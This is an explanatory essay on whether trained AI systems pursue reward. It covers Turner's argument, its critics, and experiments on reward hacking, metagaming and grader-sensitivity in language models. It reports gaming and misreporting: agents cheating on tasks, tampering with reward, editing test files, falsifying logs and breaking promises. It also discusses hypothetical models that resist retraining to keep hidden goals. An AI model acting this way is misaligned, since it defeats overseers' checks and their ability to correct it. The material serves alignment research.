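Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defends the terms "inner" and "outer" when rewards in training depend only on the system's external behaviour. He considers both coding stories inner failures, because the system was never rewarded in training for doing something the programmers did not want. By the same reasoning, CoinRun is an inner failure and the circling boat is an outer one. Byrnes thinks the terms lose their meaning when rewards also depend on a system's thoughts or motivations. He would prefer training of that kind,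 and calls purely behavioural training "almost definitely a terrible plan".

Shah replied that this was the feedback test judged by outputs, and that most real failures would combine some bad feedback with some bad generalization. It is unclear how much of the feedback must be bad for a failure to count as outer misalignment.

Byrnes's rule is still easier to apply than most, because developers can check it against a record of the training without guessing what reward the system would have received elsewhere. But it applies to a particular training run, not to the reward function itself, so it misses faults that never came up in that run. If the boat had never found the lagoon, no bad behaviour there would have earned a reward, and the training would have passed, even though the game's score would still have ranked circling above finishing.

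### What cheating rates leave out

People outside a company rarely have a record of its training, so they often must judge a system by its behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. The model may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions were inconsistent. The model could have given the same advice in each case, so the advice alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

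Current measurements of cheating have the same limitation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test uses 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

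That agent's training might have rewarded freeing up space regardless of the damage, which would be bad feedback. Or during training it might have deleted only files that nobody needed, in which case the feedback was correct but the examples were too similar. The two explanations require different fixes, and the 62.8 per cent figure does not help to choose between them.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to identifying the cause by comparing models before and after a particular stage of training. They built eight test settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The checking program only checked that every task had an answer in the right format, so a model could pass by inventing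 a summary of an article it had never seen.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models. The later model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and it gamed the tests more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. This is good evidence that something in this stage of training makes cheating more common. They could not tell how much of the cheating came from tricks that training had rewarded and how much from the general styles of reasoning that such training produces. Greater ability may also have contributed, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

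The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Five models attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of their cybersecurity tests, according to a Chinese news report on the research, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI thinks the amount of cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment techniques, and not only on how capable the model is. This makes training a likely cause, but it does not distinguish the effect of bad rewards from that of narrow data.

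Cheating rates also change a great deal when the training stays the same. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales setting, models could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, and an explicit instruction not to do so brought cheating close to zero. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed AI agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Neither percentage measures how often the agents' training had rewarded cheating.

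A model's written reasoning gives some further evidence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the program that grades them. An agent might do this because similar tricks earned rewards in training, or because it learned to satisfy graders on tasks where only honest work could do so. To find out which, developers would need to check whether any rewarded runs involved cheating.

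## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that trained systems will not usually optimize for reward. Reward changes a system during training, but the system need not have reward as a goal or even represent it.

### A robot that collects rubbish

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the learning algorithm update the robot's network. Just before the press, the network was processing rubbish, bins and the movements of the robot's arm, so the update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the camera image, grab it". After enough presses, the robot reliably tidies up.

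Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates, so it could press the button itself. Turner expects it to leave the button alone. Pressing would make it more likely to press again, but its training has never strengthened any rule about obtaining updates. Its rules are about rubbish, and a robot that turned itself into a button-presser would leave rubbish on the floor. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, in which case it would be seeking power rather than reward.

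Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. This definition concerns only behavior, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward internally. Humans give a mixed result on this test. Turner thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry, but he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

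What the robot learns depends on when it first presses the button. If it bumps into the button early in training, the update will make it more likely to press again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do, as one would keep cocaine away from a small child. This is sensible advice, but in giving it Turner concedes that some robots trained this way could come to want the button.

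### What a single update does

Since September 2023, a note at the top of Turner's essay has restricted it to model-free policy-gradient methods. "Model-free" means that the learning algorithm does not plan with a model of the environment. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters directly. If a policy with parameters θ takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the simplest version replaces θ with

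θ + α · R · ∂log π(a|s)/∂θ,

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action and α is the step size.

Suppose the robot is next to an empty bottle and can either pick it up or drive past. The policy has one adjustable number for each action, called a logit. If x is the logit for picking up and y the logit for driving past, the probability of picking up is

eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

Both logits start at zero, so the probability is 0.5. The robot happens to pick up the bottle and gets a reward of 1. The derivative of log π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to x and −0.5 with respect to y. With a step size of 1, x becomes 0.5 and y becomes −0.5, and the probability of picking up a bottle rises to about 0.73. If the robot picks up the next bottle too, the probability rises to 0.82.

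The robot never drove past, so driving past contributed nothing to these updates. They would have been the same if driving past earned a reward of a million, and the probability of driving past would still have fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. If the robot had driven past once and received the million, a single update would have made driving past almost certain. The method favours the most rewarding action only among those the robot tries.

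This matters most for rare actions. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing its own button at each step, and training lasts a million steps. It will press the button in only about one training run in a thousand. In the other runs, the size of the reward for pressing makes no difference to the finished robot.

The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, and the policy does not receive it as an input. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner points out that developers could overwrite the reward function after each update and restore it before the next without changing the trained network.

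The formula doesn't prove everything in the robot's story, because it determines how the parameters change but doesn't show what those changes do inside a large network. Turner corrected his essay in November 2022 because the original said that policy gradients reinforce the computations that came before a reward, which is not true in general. The corrected version says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He still expects training to build on concepts the network already uses, much as somebody who runs from wolves could easily learn to run from bears. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

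### Three claims under one title

In December 2025 Turner separated three claims that he had not distinguished in the essay: that reward is not by definition the optimization target, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that trained systems will not mainly pursue reward.

One reader objected to the first claim that reinforcement-learning agents optimize reward by definition, so a system that does not optimize reward is not a reinforcement-learning agent. Turner is right that this definition does not determine what a trained policy pursues. The objection confuses the learning algorithm with the policy it trains. On average, each policy-gradient update moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, so reward is the target of the training. But the trained bottle-collecting policy consists of two numbers, 0.77 and −0.77, and neither refers to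 reward.

Turner reports a disagreement with Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio presented reward maximization as a danger of reinforcement learning. A reader suggested that Bengio had only meant that training searches for a policy with high reward. Turner replied that Bengio had been describing how trained policies would behave in new situations, though Bengio later seemed to back down. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agreed that the claim that a system will optimize reward is not a tautology, but later added that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

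Second, Turner thinks most practitioners treat a reward as a measure of how good an outcome is, when they should treat it as a way to shape the system. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not value lifted paws, and the training would fail if the dog learned nothing more.

Even so, some reward functions rank outcomes as their designers would. Turner accepts that rewarding a chess program for winning, and leaving the rest to training, is a good approach. So the claim holds if it means that a reward function *need not* express what its designers want, but not if it means that none can.

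The third claim is a forecast that evidence could refute. Turner expected capable systems to have some desire for reward alongside stronger desires for other things, and he never said that reward-seeking was impossible. Ngo had earlier made a similar point about objective functions, but he thought that Turner had stated it far too strongly and overestimated how many people were making the mistake.

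Turner's forecast is only about systems that would pursue the number the training software records as reward, for instance by altering the software that computes it. A coding agent that passes its tests by writing the expected answers into the program is gaming its specification, but it may have learned to value passing tests without caring about the recorded number.

### The argument from selection

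A common reason to expect reward-seeking is that training selects for systems with high reward. Turner replies that this selection does not guarantee reward-seeking, since evolution selected for reproductive success and humans mostly pursue other goals.

The example refutes a guarantee, but is weak evidence about what usually happens. Turner gives more weight to the reward system inside each person's brain. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing his own future reward, even if past rewards helped to make him loyal. One critic answered that brains do much more than search for behaviour with high reward, so we can learn little from human motives about reinforcement learning in machines. Byrnes replied that reinforcement learning programs also contain many other parts. Still, he would have made the more modest claim that a trained agent won't *necessarily*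 try to maximize reward.

Turner also argues that selecting for reward means selecting for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that wants tidy rooms will get as much reward as one that wants reward itself, so selection doesn't favor the reward-seeker. The CoinRun agent apparently learned to pursue such a correlate, the end of the level.

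This works only if the correlate and the reward always go together in training. Suppose the person with the button watches 100 rooms through a camera and presses it whenever the floor looks clear. In 90 rooms, the robot can reach the bin. In the other 10, something blocks the bin, but the robot can push the rubbish behind a sofa.

| What the robot pursues | Rewards in 100 rooms | Would it press an unattended button? |
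|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in the bin | 90 | No |
| Floors that look clear on camera | 100 | No |
| Reward | 100 | Yes |

Training now favours both of the other robots over the one the person wanted. As the critic said, a system that picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that just tries to do the task. But the middle row shows that training can select against the intended goal without selecting for a reward optimizer, since the robot that wants clear-looking floors is a nuisance but doesn't care about the button.

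Enough variety in training could close the gap between the two top scorers. A robot that also had to wash dishes and fold laundry for different people, each with different blind spots, would need many separate rules about what looks good to whom, while a single rule about reward would cover every case. Turner wrote in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward, but that it would reinforce the rewarded activities just as strongly.

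### What the convergence theorems assume

Another argument for reward-seeking relies on theorems guaranteeing that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states, so a large reward anywhere gradually raises the estimates of all the states that lead to it. In Turner's illustration, if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the algorithm would eventually send you there to take it.

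People mostly don't do this, which Turner explains by arguing that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world. The guarantees apply only if the algorithm accounts for every action in every state. A robot that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible designer would let it. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit". One reader pointed out that some people do travel abroad for drugs, and that some become addicts.

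Byrnes added a reason why a capable system might explore even less. If the robot already wants rubbish in bins and understands how training works, it may avoid situations where it could get reward without tidying, because the resulting updates would change what it wants. This would protect its goal even if its reward function had a serious flaw. Byrnes compared this behaviour to his own decision to stay away from highly addictive drugs.

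The critic replied that the robot would first have to acquire the goal of tidying, and that incomplete exploration would teach it that goal only if reward and tidying coincided almost perfectly in practice. In the camera example, they don't match in one room in ten, and the robot could hardly avoid those rooms. A chatbot whose answers people rate has the same problem, since it may nearly always be able to score slightly higher by predicting what the rater will like. Byrnes's defence is more convincing where the only way to get undeserved reward is to do something drastic, such as seizing the button.

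### Systems that plan

A system that plans can choose an action it has never tried. If it models its surroundings and searches for the plan with the most reward, it could press the button even if it has never pressed it before. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all possible plans and explicitly maximizes reward. He does not think AIXI resembles anything real training would produce.

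The writer Gwern Branwen objected that real planning systems also optimize reward. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games by searching through future moves, using a neural network to estimate how good each position is. Gwern argues that with enough search the program would reach the ends of games, where the actual reward for winning or losing would override any mistakes in the network's estimates. In his view the network only stores the results of previous searches. He notes that such programs will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory more certain, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

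Turner answered that AlphaZero gets most of its strength from its network's estimates, which may track things that correlated with winning in the past. He agreed that a system would be optimizing reward if most of its power came from searching directly for reward.

AlphaZero can't settle the question because its task is to win and it is rewarded for winning, so it never faces the choice in Turner's definition between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. A planner that searched for points in CoastRunners would circle instead of finishing the race, which would already be a problem for its designers. It still wouldn't tamper with the scoreboard unless its model of the world included the scoreboard and its search counted a false score as a real one.

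Gwern also argued that the claim still fails when restricted to model-free methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that learns to plan or adapt. His example is a choice between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever. If the rewards swap after training, it keeps choosing left and gets 0, as Turner would predict.

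We could also train a recurrent network, which has a memory, by the same method, giving it the history of its rewards as an input and swapping the levers from time to time. If we swap them again after training has ended, the network picks the wrong lever perhaps five times, then changes to the right one, even though its parameters stay fixed. It has learned to infer from missing rewards that the levers have swapped, and to act to get the reward back.

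So one cannot infer how a trained system will behave just from the kind of algorithm that trained it. Gwern notes that a planning algorithm can also train a policy that does not optimize reward. But the recurrent network, unlike Turner's robot, could see its rewards, and its training penalized any fixed habit. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the results as it works is somewhere between the two.

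Another critic pointed out that researchers keep the reinforcement-learning methods that achieve high reward, so reward is at least the researchers' target. The critic expected a method developed to score highly in many environments to produce something closer to a true reward maximizer than the agents in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, which only had to be good enough to study. Turner suspected that this selection pressure was too weak to make policies care about reward. The researchers' selection has the same ambiguity as training, because a method that teaches a system to win games will score as well on a benchmark as one that teaches it to want points. However, better methods explore more thoroughly, which weakens Turner's argument from untried actions.

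### Selecting motives by the behaviour they cause

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Mallen and Shlegeris combine Turner's account of learning with the argument from selection. Their basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI system that influences the system's actions, such as the robot's rule for grabbing rubbish. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. A rule for seeking reward is one of the patterns that might gain influence this way.

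Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result. The result can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one, so a system can have a motivation without being an agent with long-term goals. To predict how well a motivation will do, they draw a causal diagram. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. A motivation that leads to higher reward gains more influence over what the system does after training.

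Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 tasks, 50 of which have a faulty test that only an incorrect program can pass. An agent that always writes the correct program would pass 950 of the tests, while four other kinds of agent could pass all 1,000. The last column of the table concerns what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful.

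| Motivation | Passes in training | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers want | 950 | Refuses |
| Get reward | 1,000 | Accepts, even if developers will then retrain it |
| Keep influence after training | 1,000 | Refuses, to avoid retraining |
| Pursue a hidden long-term goal | 1,000 | Probably refuses, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrow motives, such as passing every test | 1,000 | Depends on the mixture |

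Reward on these tasks favours all four over the agent that the developers wanted, but it does not favour any of the four over the others. Which of them emerges depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything other than reward that makes a motivation more or less likely. An agent with a hidden goal has to work out each time why good behaviour serves that goal, which may make it less likely to emerge if training favours quicker reasoning. But there are many possible long-term goals, and almost any of them would give an agent a reason to behave well in training. Pretraining on human text may also make the intended motivation more likely than its 950 passes would suggest.

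They also give a reason why training might favor reward-seeking over narrow motives. When a new kind of task appears, an agent with a separate habit for each old task has no suitable habit, while one that seeks reward can work out what to do. Each time this happens, training strengthens the more general motive. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a handful of narrow motives may be enough.

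The model undermines Turner's suggestion that selection gives no advantage to reward-seekers, because real rewards contain faults and a reward-seeker can exploit all of them. It does not restore the older view that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by default. Selection also acts only on behaviour that has occurred. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without certain forms of cheating that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them, like the robot that never drove past a bottle.

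They admit that the order of events could make their model much less useful. If an agent tries a crude trick early on and is penalized, it may never attempt a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Its final motives would then depend on that early penalty as well as on which motives earn the most reward.

### Models that have read about reward

Turner's original argument relied on a new robot knowing nothing about reward. He thought that for reward to become a system's main motive, the system would probably have to seek it early in training, before other motives took hold. When asked why the robot might not think about reward anyway, Turner imagined one that puts away rubbish in a blue room, and asked why it would not come to care about blue walls.

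The comparison is much less convincing for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn from enormous amounts of text, including text about AI systems that seek reward. They therefore already have the concept of reward, and they have more reason to connect it with their own situation than to think about blue walls. If a model reasons about reward even occasionally and does well as a result, training can reinforce that reasoning.

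Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what pretraining would change. In December 2025 he withdrew the argument from ignorance and said he now considered reward optimization more likely than before. One further reason he gave was that models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, and may act it out. Another was that it seemed easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

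He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer. To count as evidence against him, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied situations, without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged this. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This is a demanding standard, and experiments on reward-seeking in language models could find a good deal of worrying behaviour that does not meet it.

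### Turner's case against the inner/outer split

If trained systems do not usually pursue their reward, designers may not need a reward that would be safe to pursue. Turner develops this idea in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He argues against a three-step plan: write a loss or reward function that captures what people want, train the system on it, and make the system care only about that function. He took the plan's outline from an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but did not claim it was Christiano's preferred approach.

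The first step requires an evaluation that a very capable system cannot fool. In Turner's example, a system meant to make diamonds cares instead about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans. It will look for plans the evaluator rates highly, including ones that produce no diamonds. A system that cared about diamonds themselves would have no reason to do this. Turner compares relying on such an evaluation to building a machine that cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that it can only make toasters by making diamonds.

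He adds that no physical reward process can be perfectly safe to maximize. Suppose a machine records 1 point for each day of good behaviour. A system that tampers with the machine gets a penalty of 500 points on the first day but can record 1,000 points on every day after that. Over 1,000 days, good behaviour scores 1,000 points and tampering scores 998,500. If the system can keep raising the number, a larger penalty only delays the day when tampering scores higher.

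The second step assumes that the reward must resemble the goal. Turner compares a reward function to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. Suppose a person watches an AI system through one-way glass and rewards it whenever it solves a maze and touches the gold coin at the end. A convincing video could fool this person, and a system that wanted any metal disc would earn the same rewards. But if the system comes to care about gold coins, neither weakness matters. Turner presents this example in an imagined dialogue with Hubinger, who agreed that the dialogue represented him fairly. In it, Hubinger accepts the point in principle but expects that real developers would need more rewards to rule out silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

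A reward that looks right can also make a system's values worse. In another of Turner's examples, developers have a system that cares about people, and want it never to leave the laboratory without permission. They test it in a scenario where somebody outside will die unless it leaves at once. It leaves, and they penalize it. The penalty follows their rule, but it may teach the system to care less about people who are dying.

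The third step requires the system to pursue only the objective. Turner points out that people acquire values such as friendship and patriotism partly through rewards in the brain, without caring only about those rewards. In the usual terminology, human values are therefore the result of an inner alignment failure, and no one has seen them arise any other way. He estimates that this is about one bit of evidence, which would halve the odds that inner alignment is a good way to instil such values. That is a modest shift, and anyone who thinks brains differ greatly from artificial networks could reasonably make it smaller.

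One reviewer accepted Turner's comparison of loss functions to chisels but concluded that it makes alignment look harder. If a loss function does not determine what a system will want, the reviewer argued, designers have even less control than they thought. Turner gives a partial answer. He admits that designers control reward functions much better than they control learned values, and that a precise theory of how training shapes a network is unlikely to arrive in time. He still thinks rough predictions of what a system will learn from training are more useful than a search for a perfect reward.

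Turner mainly attacks a strategy, and says he objects to some uses of "outer" and "inner" more than others. Hubinger has accepted part of the criticism. In a passage Turner quotes, Hubinger calls it a mistake to base the terms on the assumption that developers should find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it. Turner agrees that, other things being equal, developers should reward good behaviour and penalize bad behaviour.

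### Three readings of "misaligned training process"

Someone who calls a training process misaligned might mean that its objective differs from what the designers intend, that the models that score best on the objective would be bad, or that the process tends to produce bad models. Turner's three claims affect these readings differently.

| Reading | Reward is not the target by definition | Reward functions do not represent goals | Trained systems will not mainly pursue reward |
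|---|---|---|---|
| The objective differs from intent | Survives | Survives as a difference in how the two rank behaviour | Survives, but predicts little by itself |
| Optimal models would be bad | Survives as a statement about possible models | Survives, because a score can rank models without stating a goal | Survives, but may not describe the model that training produces |
| The process tends to produce bad models | Survives | Survives | Survives, if the forecast does not rest on reward-seeking |

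The difference between objective and intent is the easiest to find before training. The person with the camera would rather have rubbish in the bin than behind the sofa, but the reward is the same for both. This comparison works only if the designers' wishes rank behaviour in some way, and it cannot show how much harm the difference will do. A treat for lifting its paws helps train a dog even though the trainer ultimately wants something else, and a loss that ignores how harmful medical errors are can train a better model than one that accounts for it.

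Asking how an optimal model would behave is a stricter test than asking what ordinary training would produce. If tampering counts, almost any reward that a real machine records will fail this test, as in the tic-tac-toe example, even where ordinary training would produce a harmless program. The test becomes more informative as training or planning searches more thoroughly. In the coding example, a cheating agent can get 50 extra passes, and training could reinforce that advantage even if the agent never comes to care about reward.

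The claim that a training process tends to produce bad models is closest to what Turner wants developers to discuss, and it is compatible with all three of his claims. It can hold whether the system pursues reward, a correlate of reward or nothing at all, as long as the forecast of bad behaviour has some other support. But the claim is about the whole training setup. The same reward function may produce different models if developers change the training prompt, or if a robot happens to bump into a button in its first hour. Blaming the reward alone therefore requires evidence that changing only the reward would have led to better models.

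A claim about what a training process "tends" to produce also needs a frequency. If one training run in twenty produces a robot that hides rubbish behind the sofa, a household might accept that, but a hospital using the same process to train a robot that handles infected waste should not. Developers can't determine this frequency from the reward function, so they have to estimate it by training several robots, or by understanding the learning process much better than anyone does now.

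## Experiments on whether trained language models seek reward

Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer, a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Several experiments on language models bear on this prediction, but they measure different things. A model can be sensitive to the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, for example by writing code with single quotation marks because it believes the grader favors them. It can tamper with reward, perhaps by rewriting the program that calculates its score. It can also value reward for its own sake. A model can do any one of these without the others, just as a student who writes whatever the examiner likes may never think of breaking in to change the marks, and may want good marks only to get a job.

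### Two earlier experiments

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Anthropic tried to nudge the company's Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Turner counts only 8 modifications in 33,000 trials, although the reward function was plainly broken, and takes this as support for his forecast. The result is good evidence that Claude had little inclination to tamper in that setting, but a model can seek a high score without trying to rewrite the program that computes it. Turner himself notes that choosing ordinary actions because they maximize reward would also be reward optimization, and that researchers cannot yet reliably test why a model chose an action.

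In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied a language model's sensitivity to a grader's preferences. They invented 52 errors in reward models, the programs that imitate human ratings during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate does not belong. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and paper abstracts that presented the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. No training example rewarded it for exploiting the other 5.

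The model began to exploit those 5 as well. It also exploited errors it first encountered in the prompt. In one example, the prompt included a news article about reward models' preference for blocks of computer code, and the model put a pointless code block in its answer to a question about solar panels. It was less likely to do this kind of thing if the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians. Models trained without the made-up documents showed much less of this behaviour.

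This is hard to explain as 47 separate habits, since none of them would lead the model to add code blocks. Marks and colleagues showed that a language model can acquire a general tendency to please reward models. But they created the tendency on purpose, to test methods of detecting it, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

### What a model writes about reward

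Many recent models reason in text before they answer, and some of that text mentions graders and rewards. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a report on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined such text from o3, one of the company's reasoning models. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task presents. For instance, a model filling in a safety log might reason about which keywords a scoring program will look for.

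One experiment compared versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities, before any safety training. Metagaming increased during this training in tests of both alignment and capability. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks.

Turner lists four possible explanations for o3 writing a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X", not all of which imply that o3 wants reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, in which AI systems reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to some other goal, or it may value reward for itself. Turner originally argued only against the last possibility.

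OpenAI's report gives some reason to suspect that o3 used words like "reward" loosely. Late in training, it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and it used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research group, for many things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from o3's written reasoning why it misbehaved.

A model's silence about reward is also ambiguous. In a test where o3 could falsify a log to avoid penalties, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples before safety training to 2.7 per cent in the released version, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The released model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

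*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of o3. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint that the other kind will earn more reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released one. It did not follow a hint labelled "cost" instead of "reward", so it was not just following any hint. It sometimes followed the reward hint even when warned that a person would review its reasoning, and it sometimes treated the warning as a bluff.

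In the discussion of this test, one participant concluded that "we can't tell" whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Another replied that a model with a secret long-term goal would be foolish to reveal it so easily. The first participant answered that such a model could reasonably expect no serious consequences, since developers rarely retrain a model heavily over one toy test.

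### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes about itself. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they change the model's belief about what the grader rewards and check whether its behaviour changes too.

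The researchers plant the belief through training because a model might disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test. They first describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders give higher scores to Python code that builds lists with comprehensions (a compact one-line form) instead of loops. A language model extracts separate facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then train the model under test to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. The documents describe what graders reward but never how AI systems respond, so the model cannot simply copy the behaviour.

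Planting one belief in a model is not enough to test whether it seeks reward, because a model with a different goal may also act on that belief. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wanted to help users might assume that users like whatever graders like.

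The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learns that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the grader gap is

R(graders prefer comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(graders prefer loops, users prefer comprehensions).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero. In most comparisons, the researchers replace each R with log(R/(1 − R)), because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is about as large as a rise from 98 to 98.7 per cent, since both multiply the odds by roughly 1.5.

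### The results for o3

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capabilities training. They used three harmless choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at once. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which the researchers expected to matter least. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

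Between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, the average gap in the grader's favour grew against all three other parties, with an estimated probability of 1.000 for each. Gaps between the other parties changed less, although the one between users and European law probably grew too (0.980). However, in a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.171.

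A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to edit a file to finish a programming task, but a supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if it promised never to use the editing tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

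| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty changed much more. It kept its promises even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished at any cost, so its honesty also went against the developers' supposed wishes. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested whether the copies would falsify regulatory reports.

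### How far to trust the measurement

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always correctly identified which party a version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this is because training had to overcome the original model's preference for the grader, and training did shift the model towards users on every task. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the size of any single gap is hard to interpret. Changes between checkpoints are more informative because every checkpoint learned from the same documents.

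Redwood Research supplied two more models for checking the method. It had rewarded them for passing tests on coding problems, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

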